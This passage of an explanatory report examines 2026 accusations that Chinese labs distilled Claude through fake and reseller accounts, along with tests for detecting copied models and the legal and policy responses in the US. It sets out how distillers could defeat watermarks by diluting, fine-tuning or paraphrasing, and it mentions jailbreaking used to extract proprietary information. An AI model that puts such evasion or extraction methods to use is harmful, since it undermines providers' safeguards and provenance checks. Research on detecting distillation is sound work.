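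Metadata can separate the two explanations. It is the information sent with a request apart from the prompt, such as the sending program's version, a project label or a user name. Anthropic wrote that metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. As an invented example, a coding tool might send the path of its working folder, which might contain the same unusual user name as a Moonshot engineer's public code page. Such a match would rarely occur by chance, even among a reseller's thousands of customers. This is the best evidence in the post for naming those two companies. But the requests could also have come from an employee who bought access for a private project, or from a researcher comparing Claude with the lab's own model. Anthropic did not disclose which metadata fields it used, how many accounts they matched or how many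 false matches it had ruled out.

Anthropic wrote that industry partners had "in some cases" observed the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. If a partner reached that conclusion from its own records, a mistake in Anthropic's logs is much less likely. If Anthropic first sent the partner a list of suspicious addresses and the partner then found them in its logs, the partner confirmed that the accounts were active, but not who controlled them. Anthropic did not name the partners or specify the cases.

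Anthropic based its accusation against MiniMax on metadata, infrastructure and timing. It compared the campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap, and reported that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The quick switch suggests an organised user that wanted the best available answers, but many legitimate customers also move to a new model on its first day, and some software does so automatically. Anthropic did not publish the share of ordinary coding customers' traffic that moved in the same 24 hours, which is needed for a fair comparison. It also did not name either company's model. The roadmap comparison is even weaker evidence because MiniMax releases models so often. Its executives said in March that it had released three in 108 days, so a campaign lasting a couple of months would probably overlap with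 preparations for a release.

Only the prompts bear directly on training. Anthropic published one, which it described as an approximation of those it had seen. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic said such a prompt may seem benign, but becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A legitimate firm selling a data-analysis tool would also send repetitive prompts, because it would attach the same instructions to every customer's question. But it would normally use one account and have little reason to spread the work over hundreds, though it might do so if it were in China and could get Claude only through a reseller.

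Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only its own description of the evidence, without logs, account lists or dates for the campaigns. It has good reasons for withholding some of this. Publishing the signals it detects would show distillers which ones to remove, and the logs may contain innocent customers' data. But an independent auditor could examine such material confidentially, and Anthropic announced no such review. Toner's judgment that there is "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation carries some weight, given her experience, but the evidence she cites is the three companies' own disclosures.

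### The accused companies' silence, and other uses for the answers

DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' or Bloomberg's questions about OpenAI's memo. Two days after Anthropic's post, iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* reported that Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded. Investors in MiniMax, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, seemed untroubled. Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reported that its shares rose 5.5% on the morning after the post, having dropped more than 13% the day before. On 2 March MiniMax's executives took analysts' questions about the company's results. The call record in Dolphin Research's *MiniMax (Trans)* (2026) contains nothing about Anthropic's accusation, only praise for MiniMax's efficiency and speed.

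The accused companies' silence is poor evidence of guilt. Even a company that had used Claude only to test its own models would have to admit in its reply that it got around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers. A full denial would also invite requests to see its training data. But without a reply like the detailed one DeepSeek gave about R1 in 2025, outsiders had no rival account of these 16 million exchanges to test.

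Critics therefore made the case for the accused labs, and their best argument is that heavy use of a model doesn't necessarily mean training on its output. Coding agents make many requests, because each file they open or test they run can require another one. If 500 programmers each made 200 requests a day through a coding assistant, they would reach 13 million in 130 working days. Lambert noted that Anthropic had not specified whether the labs used the API, the chat app or Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic mentioned the API and outside cloud platforms when describing the resellers, but did not say which were used in each campaign. A lab might also use Claude to clean up data it already has, which Lambert considers the most common and most benign form of distillation, or it might answer its own customers with Claude's replies. Anthropic alleged in September that Chinese labs had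 done the latter, and also gave much larger figures for copying, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

Anthropic answered that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use and reflected "deliberate capability extraction". This is persuasive for some of the traffic, because asking for the imagined reasoning behind thousands of finished answers makes little sense as everyday programming or customer service. Anthropic's description is much less detailed for MiniMax, which produced most of the exchanges. It lists agentic coding and tool use, which honest customers also buy Claude for, and gives no example of a MiniMax prompt. MiniMax may well have trained on the replies, but Anthropic's published account supports that less directly than the charge against DeepSeek, whose campaign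 was a small fraction of the size.

The same ambiguity makes detection harder in general. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by PBS, compared separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Toner warned that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too.

### The charge of a double standard

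Much of the online reaction to Anthropic's post was mockery. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) reported that commenters brought up Anthropic's own data collection. In September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. It also faced a case over scraping the discussion site Reddit. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival Grok models, joined in: "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a long Chinese rebuttal of the accusations, quotes him approvingly.

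American labs mainly defend their own training as fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that OpenAI had urged the White House to apply the doctrine to AI. In June 2025, a California court hearing a case brought by authors against Anthropic ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. The labs' complaints against distillers rely instead on contracts and on the distillers' use of fake accounts.

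These positions are legally consistent, but they favour the labs. If a model may learn from a novel because learning differs from copying, the same argument applies to a student model learning from Claude's answers. The labs' remaining advantage is that they can make every customer accept terms before seeing an answer, which a novelist whose book ended up in a pirate library had no chance to do. The Reddit case is a closer parallel than the books because it also involves automated collection from an online service.

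Chinese critics add that Western developers distil too. Fudan University cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's similar model, Vicuna, but both were university projects. It also cites Composer 2, a model that the American company Anysphere released in March 2026 for its coding tool Cursor. Anysphere did not disclose that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers noticed the name in the software's responses. But this was not distillation, because Anysphere started from parameters that Moonshot had published for anyone to download and did not need to harvest Kimi's answers.

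The Chinese government made the charge official in a later dispute. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations a double standard and said they were made without "any actual evidence". It also asserted that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but offered no evidence for this.

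Far better evidence came from Musk's own testimony on 30 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI in a California federal court. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt suggested that this meant yes, Musk said "Partly". Asked next whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way, he answered that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own.

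Musk was speaking under oath and against his company's interest, so his admission about xAI is good evidence. But he gave no quantities, and validating a model can mean just testing it. His claim about the whole industry is less reliable, because it makes xAI's conduct look normal. Still, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* noted that tech workers had already widely assumed American labs distilled one another to keep up. xAI has also complained of being distilled, according to Mahmood. If the practice is common, it is more plausible that the Chinese companies did it too, but harder to present it as a peculiarly Chinese offence.

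OpenAI did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment on the testimony. In February, Anthropic had given mostly security reasons for treating its three cases as serious. It warned that copied models could lack safeguards, that foreign governments could use them for military purposes and surveillance, and that distillation weakens American controls on chip exports. The loss of safeguards is a risk with any distiller, including an American one. The concern about foreign governments distinguishes MiniMax from xAI, but it would apply equally to a Chinese lab that had Anthropic's permission.

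Secrecy and scale are better reasons to treat the cases differently. Musk did not describe fake accounts, and nobody has published evidence that an American lab used them to collect millions of answers. But American labs can usually buy access to one another's models openly, so they have less need to hide. Lambert, who has built open models in the United States, recalled that developers there used to worry about the bans on training competitors, but became less worried during 2024. The labs had taken no action against any of the smaller developers.

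## 2025 and 2026: tests for whether a finished model was copied

Outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind the February 2026 accusations, but they can often inspect the accused models. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the parameters of models such as R1 and Kimi K2.5, and anyone can query them. If a student model keeps some trace of its teacher, an independent expert could look for that trace without trusting the accuser. Researchers have proposed several such tests since 2025. Some work very well on small models in the laboratory, but real disputes are much harder cases.

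### Names, phrases and matching answers

A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have learned to do so from the web, and shared phrases can mislead for a similar reason. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions that AI models in general tend to use the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and overuse the word "quietly". When most models share a habit, finding it in two of them is hardly evidence that one learned from the other.

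*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) cites research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Claude and a suspected copy could therefore give very similar replies to the same question even if neither developer had used the other's model.

A statistical comparison of many answers is better evidence than a few striking examples, but it still makes mistakes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how often a model gives each possible one-token reply. The test checks whether two sets of replies came from the same model, which should be easier than detecting whether one model was trained on another's answers. Its equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at a single threshold it rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. That is nearly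 2,000 wrong matches among the trial's 27,060 false pairings. Further training can also change a model's fingerprint. A model that Nvidia openly built on Meta's Llama 3.3 had a fingerprint closer to those of Alibaba's Qwen models than to that of any Llama model.

Behaviour is much better evidence of copying when the model could hardly have learned it anywhere else. In 2024, people investigating the model Llama3-V tested it on rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and their modern equivalents. Zhang and Goldstein report that the test helped link it to another model, MiniCPM. But that case involved copied parameters, and most answers harvested from other models are about ordinary subjects like programming.

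### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

The best-known test of a finished model's origin also concerned copied parameters. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's parameters, so Huawei could have copied them without collecting Qwen's answers. HonestAGI suspected upcycling, in which a developer copies a smaller model's parameters into a larger design and continues training.

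The paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), uses a simple test. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has four attention matrices, Q, K, V and O, which control how the model relates the words in a text to one another. For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. Each type of matrix then gives one curve for a model with L layers:

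S = [σ_1, σ_2, …, σ_L]

The researchers rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means the curves rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, for an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

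Yoon and colleagues also tested models with a known parent. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had nearly the same curves as the original, and a model that Alibaba had upcycled stayed similar to its smaller parent. This shows that derived models tend to score high. An accusation also requires knowing how often unrelated models score high, and twelve models is a small sample for that. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the curves partly reflect a model's architecture, so two companies that adopted similar published designs might get similar curves without copying any parameters.

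A second clue was a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, which zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it doesn't show that Huawei copied the model's parameters, because a company can run its own parameters with someone else's code. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

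Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the main charge on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had developed the model independently and trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

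Nobody with authority over both companies ruled on the dispute. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) wrote in *modelDNA* that it had run in the international press "with no neutral party able to rerun the numbers". They recalled that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days before seeing it next to the scores of unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in their comparison of 25 models and classed it as of "unclear origin".

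Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool to let outsiders run such checks routinely. It found the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main benchmark and made no false matches among 107 difficult pairs of unrelated models. A tool that wrongly matched nearly 3% of such pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 107.

Bin Adil and Aamir point out that these tools cannot detect distillation. Zhang and Goldstein showed why by training four small models, using two random starting points and two sets of data. The models' parameters were clearly related when they shared a starting point but showed no significant relation when they did not, even if the models had learned from the same data. Comparing parameters would therefore not reveal that a company had trained its own base model on Claude's answers, however many it used.

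### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

A provider can instead put a rare pattern, called a watermark, into its model's answers to detect distillation. A model often has several good words to choose from, and the watermark uses a secret key to influence the choice. In one common scheme, the key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a green list and a red list. The split changes with each new context, so readers don't notice a pattern. The teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its answers does the same to a lesser degree.

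Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, test the null hypothesis, meaning the assumption of innocence, that the student's output is independent of the key. The green list in their experiments covers a fraction γ = 0.5 of the vocabulary, so an innocent model should choose green tokens about half the time. The tester gives the suspect n different contexts and records the share g of green tokens that follow. If g is above γ, then

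p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

This p-value is an upper limit on the probability that an innocent model would score this high. In an invented example with 10,000 contexts, a green share of 51% gives p = 0.14, which is unremarkable, but 52% gives p = 0.0003. A tester can therefore detect a very faint preference if they test enough contexts.

The usual scheme raises the score of every green token equally, including bad choices. Xu and colleagues instead use a small stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, to find tokens that a student would readily learn. Token t receives the adjustment

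Δ_t = q_t × (G_t − L)

where q_t is the proxy's probability for the token, G_t is 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise, and L is the total probability of all the green tokens. Take the reply "12 pens make", and suppose the proxy gives 0.70 to "4", 0.28 to "four" and 0.02 to the mistaken "3". If "four" and "3" are green, L is 0.30. The adjustment is then +0.196 for "four", +0.014 for "3" and −0.21 for "4", before a multiplier that sets the strength of the watermark. The teacher shifts towards a harmless alternative and barely towards the mistake.

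The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher and 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models as students. They mainly report p-values. In one comparison on school mathematics, with the marked teacher's accuracy held equal, the usual scheme gave p = 0.09 and theirs gave p = 0.01. Strong marking makes the teacher less accurate. At the settings they chose for another experiment, the teacher solved only 52% of the problems with their scheme and 47% with the usual one. They expect a provider to mark only the traffic it already suspects, which would spare ordinary customers the loss of accuracy but require the provider to detect the collection of outputs while it is happening.

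Researchers at Meta have developed a more sensitive test for watermarks that do not distort the teacher's answers in this way (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, *Watermark Basins*, 2026). Training on a text moves a model's parameters in a particular direction, called a gradient. The researchers calculate this direction with a small probe model that stays the same throughout the test.

The tester first collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions and finds the average gradient they produce. The tester then has the teacher answer separate questions under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used with customers, and finds an average gradient for each key. Most of each gradient reflects the subject and ordinary language, which would make all the keys look alike. Chang and colleagues therefore remove the 100 main directions found in text from 43 models that had never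 seen the watermark. Finally, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely what remains of each gradient matches the suspect's:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If the suspect's answers contain no information about the real key, that key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It would come first once in 1,000 times, so a first-place ranking gives p = 0.001.

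Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models for each version of the watermark, using 24 model designs with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier test that uses only a suspect model's text detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had also learned little mathematics from the teacher.

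The false-positive rate is an average over possible keys, but a provider may use only one. Chang and colleagues tested 1,000 keys on 43 innocent models, each at three settings, using a threshold that should flag 5% of them. The median key flagged 4.3%, but the worst flagged 23% to 26%, depending on the version of the watermark. By chance alone, the worst of 1,000 keys would typically flag no more than about 13.5%. Before accusing anyone, a provider would need to test its own key on many innocent models.

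### Traces in how a model converses

A provider can also mark a model's conversational behavior, which may survive rewording better. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model hidden instructions to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's purpose or circumstances. In a first experiment, a small Qwen student trained on those answers ended 450 of 452 replies with a question mark, compared with 23 for a student trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers.

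The main experiment used a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and 63 students from three model families, each with roughly 1 billion parameters. Another AI model judged whether each reply contained the marker. Students based on Google's Gemma produced the marker at 88.9% of the teacher's rate, compared with 80.9% for OLMo and 45.2% for Qwen. In some versions, only about a fifth of the training answers contained the marker, but the students still produced it more often than students trained without it.

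These figures measure how well a habit transfers, not how reliably an auditor can identify a copied model. Many chatbots ask follow-up questions without having learned to do so from Llama. A distiller can also easily remove the habit with a script that deletes a question from the end of every answer. Yang and colleagues tested rewording the users' prompts but left rewriting the teacher's answers for later work.

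### Comparing a suspect with models of known origin

Distillation inference does not require a watermark. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, built two groups of comparison models. One group learned from the teacher's reasoning traces, and the other learned from reference answers to the same questions, without the teacher. The test then asks which group the suspect f resembles. For a teacher T, the hypotheses are:

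H0: f was trained independently of T

H1: f was distilled from T

The auditor takes questions that the suspect's developer is believed to have sent to the teacher, and measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning. For question i, let g_i(f) be the average log-probability that f gives to the tokens in that reasoning. The distilled models' scores on the question have mean μ_D,i and standard deviation s_D,i, and the independent models' scores have μ_I,i and s_I,i. Treating both groups as normally distributed, with density N, the evidence from one question is

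λ_i(f) = log [ N(g_i(f); μ_D,i, s_D,i) / N(g_i(f); μ_I,i, s_I,i) ]

A positive value favours distillation, and a negative value favours independence. The auditor adds up the evidence and compares the suspect with the M independent models:

Λ(f) = Σ_i λ_i(f)

p = (1 + number of independent models with Λ at least as high as Λ(f)) / (M + 1)

The auditor rejects H0 if p is below a level α chosen in advance.

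The addition matters because a single question gives very weak evidence. In a hypothetical example, distilled models average −0.9 on a question, independent ones average −1.0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect that scores −0.9 gets λ = 0.125, which means that score is only 1.13 times as likely from a distilled model as from an independent one. If λ averages 0.125 over 500 questions, their sum Λ is 62.5. An independent model would average about −62.5, so the two groups would hardly ever overlap.

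Chen and Du found the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, 3-billion-parameter Llama students, 500 questions and 50 comparison models in each group. Individual questions barely separated the groups, but with all 500 combined, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one at α = 0.02. It also worked with a score that can be calculated from generated text alone. With 50 comparison models, the p-value cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, so reaching 0.001 would take 999. That is feasible for small models but extremely expensive for models the size of R1.

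The independent group was also easy to tell apart. A real lab that had never used Claude would probably still train on long reasoning traces, perhaps from its own models. Those traces might make its model better at predicting Claude's reasoning than one trained only on reference answers. Chen and Du did not test such a model, so their perfect score does not cover the most realistic kind of false positive.

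*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) reverses the comparison for models that handle both images and text by having the teacher score the suspect's answers. A teacher tends to assign unusually high probability to its student's answers. The test also uses reference models, because any competent model gives predictable answers to easy questions. It needs no watermark either, but its reliability depends on choosing reference models that resemble an honest competitor.

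### The tests against the real disputes

A watermark can only reveal copying that took place after the provider introduced it. Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a text watermark, because EU law now requires AI companies to mark generated content. The 16 million exchanges it had reported in February predate the watermark, so it cannot reveal copying from them. Anthropic is also adding the watermark to older models, but warns that outputs from one of them, Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry it when the customer changes certain sampling settings.

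Detection also depends on what kind of output was copied. Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID, which Chang and colleagues also tested. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected all 50 student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 96% when it depended on three. But those models were trained on mathematical reasoning written in prose. Anthropic says the watermark is generally sparser in code, where one wrong token can break a program. Much of what MiniMax allegedly wanted was code, and MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the reported exchanges.

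A watermark soon becomes hard to detect as unmarked material is added to the training data. When at most 10% of the training traces carried a three-token watermark, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance, and its detection rate passed 90% only when three-quarters of the traces carried it. The unmarked traces came from the same teacher, but a lab that combined Claude's answers with those of GPT, Gemini and its own models would dilute the signal in much the same way. R1's second fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, and if that many examples in a set of that size had come from Claude, they would make up about 19% of it.

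Later training has mixed effects on detection. Chang and colleagues gave distilled 3-billion-parameter students further treatment and repeated the test at a 1% false-positive rate, so a detection rate of 1% in this table is no better than chance.

| Treatment after distillation | Detected, one-token watermark | Detected, three-token watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Compressing the parameters to 8 bits | 100% | 99% |
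| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 100% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics in eight languages | 16% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on code and science reasoning | 1% | 1% |

The last treatment used 1,900 unmarked traces, the same number as the original distillation. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 had several rounds of training, so a lab could easily hide a watermark this way without knowing it was there. But evidence remains in the parameters. A different test, given the parameters and the exact answers the students had learned from, still caught at least 82% of them after the same fine-tuning. An accuser with complete logs would have those answers and, if the model was published, the parameters too.

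A distiller who suspects a watermark can have another model rewrite the answers before training on them. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark from a text. Chang and colleagues found that rewriting also suppresses the signal in the student's text, though some of it remains in the student's parameters. Distillation inference held up better in a small trial by Chen and Du. At α = 0.05, it still flagged all the students trained on paraphrased reasoning, but the students' scores fell between those of the two comparison groups, so a stricter test might have missed them.

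All these students are far smaller than the accused models. R1 has roughly 80 times as many parameters as the largest student in Chang and colleagues' study, and it went through far more training. The experiments so far don't show whether larger models would learn a faint pattern more thoroughly or whether the rest of their training would obscure it.

### What an independent auditor would need

The accusations that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made public up to February 2026 relied on account evidence. None cited a watermark or a p-value for the accused company's model. Xu and colleagues discussed claims that AI companies distil their competitors, and wrote that "parties lack statistically grounded methods to evidence such assertions". HonestAGI based a public accusation on a test of the finished model, but it alleged copying of parameters rather than distillation.

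An auditor applying one of the newer tests would need material from both sides. The provider would have to hand over its watermark key, or enough marked text to run the test, and prove that it had fixed the key before choosing a suspect. Otherwise it could try many keys and present one that happened to match. For distillation inference, the provider would also have to supply the logged prompts. If it had attributed those prompts to the wrong company, the test would probably find nothing, so a positive result would also support the attribution.

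The accused company would need to confirm which version of its model the auditor was testing. Published parameters are best, because a company could quietly change a model that it serves through an API. The auditor would also have to test the model on the subject it had learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues' student models had learned mathematics from the teacher, and when the questions were about programming, the test detected copying only 1% to 5% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the version of the watermark.

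The auditor would then need comparison models of similar size and ability that were not copied from the one in question, including some trained on the web's AI-written text and some distilled from other teachers. It would also have to count every model it tested. If it screened 50 such models at α = 0.02, it should expect to flag one, and the chance of flagging at least one would be about 64%. Publishing only the flagged result would make an innocent company look guilty.

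Even a sound positive result would not show how the developer got the teacher's text. A few watermarked answers among billions of web pages would probably go undetected, but a developer who fine-tuned on a public collection of Claude's answers could test positive without opening a Claude account. To rule that out, the auditor would still need the accused company's training files and the provider's logs, and could then search the files for the logged answers.

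## April to July 2026: the White House memo, the House bill and the limits of existing law

The logs and training files that could settle these accusations are private, and neither side has to show them to an outside auditor. A court or a government can sometimes compel disclosure, but an American court has little power to obtain files in Hangzhou. Between 15 and 23 April 2026, two congressmen introduced a bill to punish foreign distillers, one House committee questioned experts about the problem, another approved the bill, and the White House endorsed the companies' accusations in a memo. No AI lab appears to have ever sued over distillation, perhaps partly because existing law fits the conduct poorly.

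### The hearing of 16 April

The House Select Committee on the CCP called its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The three witnesses, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, Kyle Chan and Yusuf Mahmood, all came from American think tanks, and nobody from the accusing labs or the accused companies testified.

Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether distillation was the most significant way for China to acquire advanced models illicitly. None of the three witnesses gave a plain yes, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Chan called it "certainly a major issue" but thought access to computing power was "up there". Mahmood pointed to the theft of parameter files and said American companies could not stop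 the Chinese state if it decided to take them. Alperovitch said the leading researchers he had spoken to consistently attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and American chips.

In his written testimony, Mahmood argued that Chinese models trail American ones by a steady interval of about seven months. He thought distillation would naturally produce this pattern and independent innovation was highly unlikely to. But companies that read the same published research and train on fewer chips could also stay a steady distance behind. Mahmood conceded that the effect of distillation on Chinese progress was "hard to estimate". He also wrote that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand examples for R1, citing DeepSeek's own paper. DeepSeek does describe a few thousand worked solutions there, but says they came from its own model, R1-Zero.

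Chips got much of the attention that day. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) began with chip smuggling. The committee also released a report, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), which accused China of extracting American models' abilities "through industrial-scale fraud". But the summary recommends four bills on chip exports, related controls and cloud access, and omits the distillation bill that Moolenaar had co-sponsored the day before.

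### The White House memo

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo, NSTM-4, on "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run by foreign entities based mainly in China. He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reported. They also used jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, to expose proprietary information. Kratsios objected to unauthorised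 collection on an industrial scale, but treated legitimate distillation as a "vital part" of making open models.

In a passage that Asia Times quoted, he also acknowledged that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The copying described in the memo is therefore less than the theft of a model.

The memo committed the administration to four things:

- telling American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, including the tactics and the actors involved
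- helping those companies coordinate their defences with one another
- working with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping the campaigns
- exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

The memo was a nonbinding statement of policy, and the White House announced no sanctions with it, as The Next Web noted. The think tank IAPS wanted the administration to name the legal powers it would use. IAPS also thought the memo should have dealt with chips, because a distiller needs computing power to train a model on harvested answers.

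The memo would be the first confirmation from outside the companies if American intelligence agencies had gathered their own evidence, but its "tens of thousands" of accounts could simply be Anthropic's figure of 24,000, published two months earlier. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours tough action, still described the debate as "based on corporate disclosures by the targeted labs".

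According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. President Trump was due in China three weeks later. In June he ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect American models from distillation, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported.

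Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, complicated the promise to help companies coordinate. A lab that spots a network of fake accounts would want to warn its rivals within hours, before the network targets them too. Just Security thought that courts would probably accept such narrow exchanges but that cautious company lawyers would still slow them down. The Law Reform Institute therefore asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like the statement they issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information. A Senate bill proposed in July, outlined in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would give AI developers a legal defence for working together in good faith solely against listed security risks, including distillation.

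### What a lab would have to prove in court

Suppose a company in Shenzhen opens 300 accounts with an American lab under false names and collects a million answers. The lab notices and closes the accounts. The company opens 300 more, collects another million and trains a competing chatbot on all two million. The lab could consider four main legal claims.

To win a claim for breach of contract, the lab must prove that the Shenzhen company accepted its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. Toner told senators that the three American companies had classed the conduct as "a contractual violation". The breach itself is easy to prove. But because the names are false, the lab first has to tie the accounts to the company, using the same addresses, payments and metadata that left room for doubt in February. If a proxy reseller opened the accounts, the company may never have accepted the terms. The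 lab then has to estimate how many sales it lost because the chatbot learned from its answers, rather than because the chatbot was cheap. If it wins, it has to collect the money from a company that may own nothing in the United States.

**Computer fraud.** The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who enter a computer system without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillers log in the ordinary way, with passwords and API keys. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use, because the law concerns which information a person may reach, not why they want it. Training a rival model on answers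 that any customer may request looks like the same kind of improper purpose.

The second batch of 300 accounts is a better target, because by then the lab had shut the company out. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who got past the login of a public state website by entering other people's details. The comparison is inexact because those defendants extracted protected records, while a distiller receives replies to its own questions. Sokhansanj still considers this law the most promising route, which would punish the evasion whatever the company did with the answers afterwards. But prosecutors would also have to reach defendants overseas. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, lists this as a weakness of existing law.

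A **trade secrets** claim requires the lab to show that it had valuable secret information, took reasonable steps to protect it, and lost it through improper means. The lab's parameters and training methods could qualify, but the Shenzhen company received only answers, which the lab gives to anyone with an account. Huxiu adds that it is hard to prove a connection between those answers and the rival model's abilities, and tests of finished models cannot yet reliably prove one.

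The lab's best argument is that millions of answers together reveal something no ordinary customer could learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court let a similar claim proceed against a competitor accused of scraping life insurance quotes in bulk. Each quote was public, but the competitor had allegedly taken enough to copy much of a private database. Sokhansanj thinks distillation falls outside that ruling, which also involved allegations of copied software code. A language model has no comparable database of finished answers for a scraper to reconstruct.

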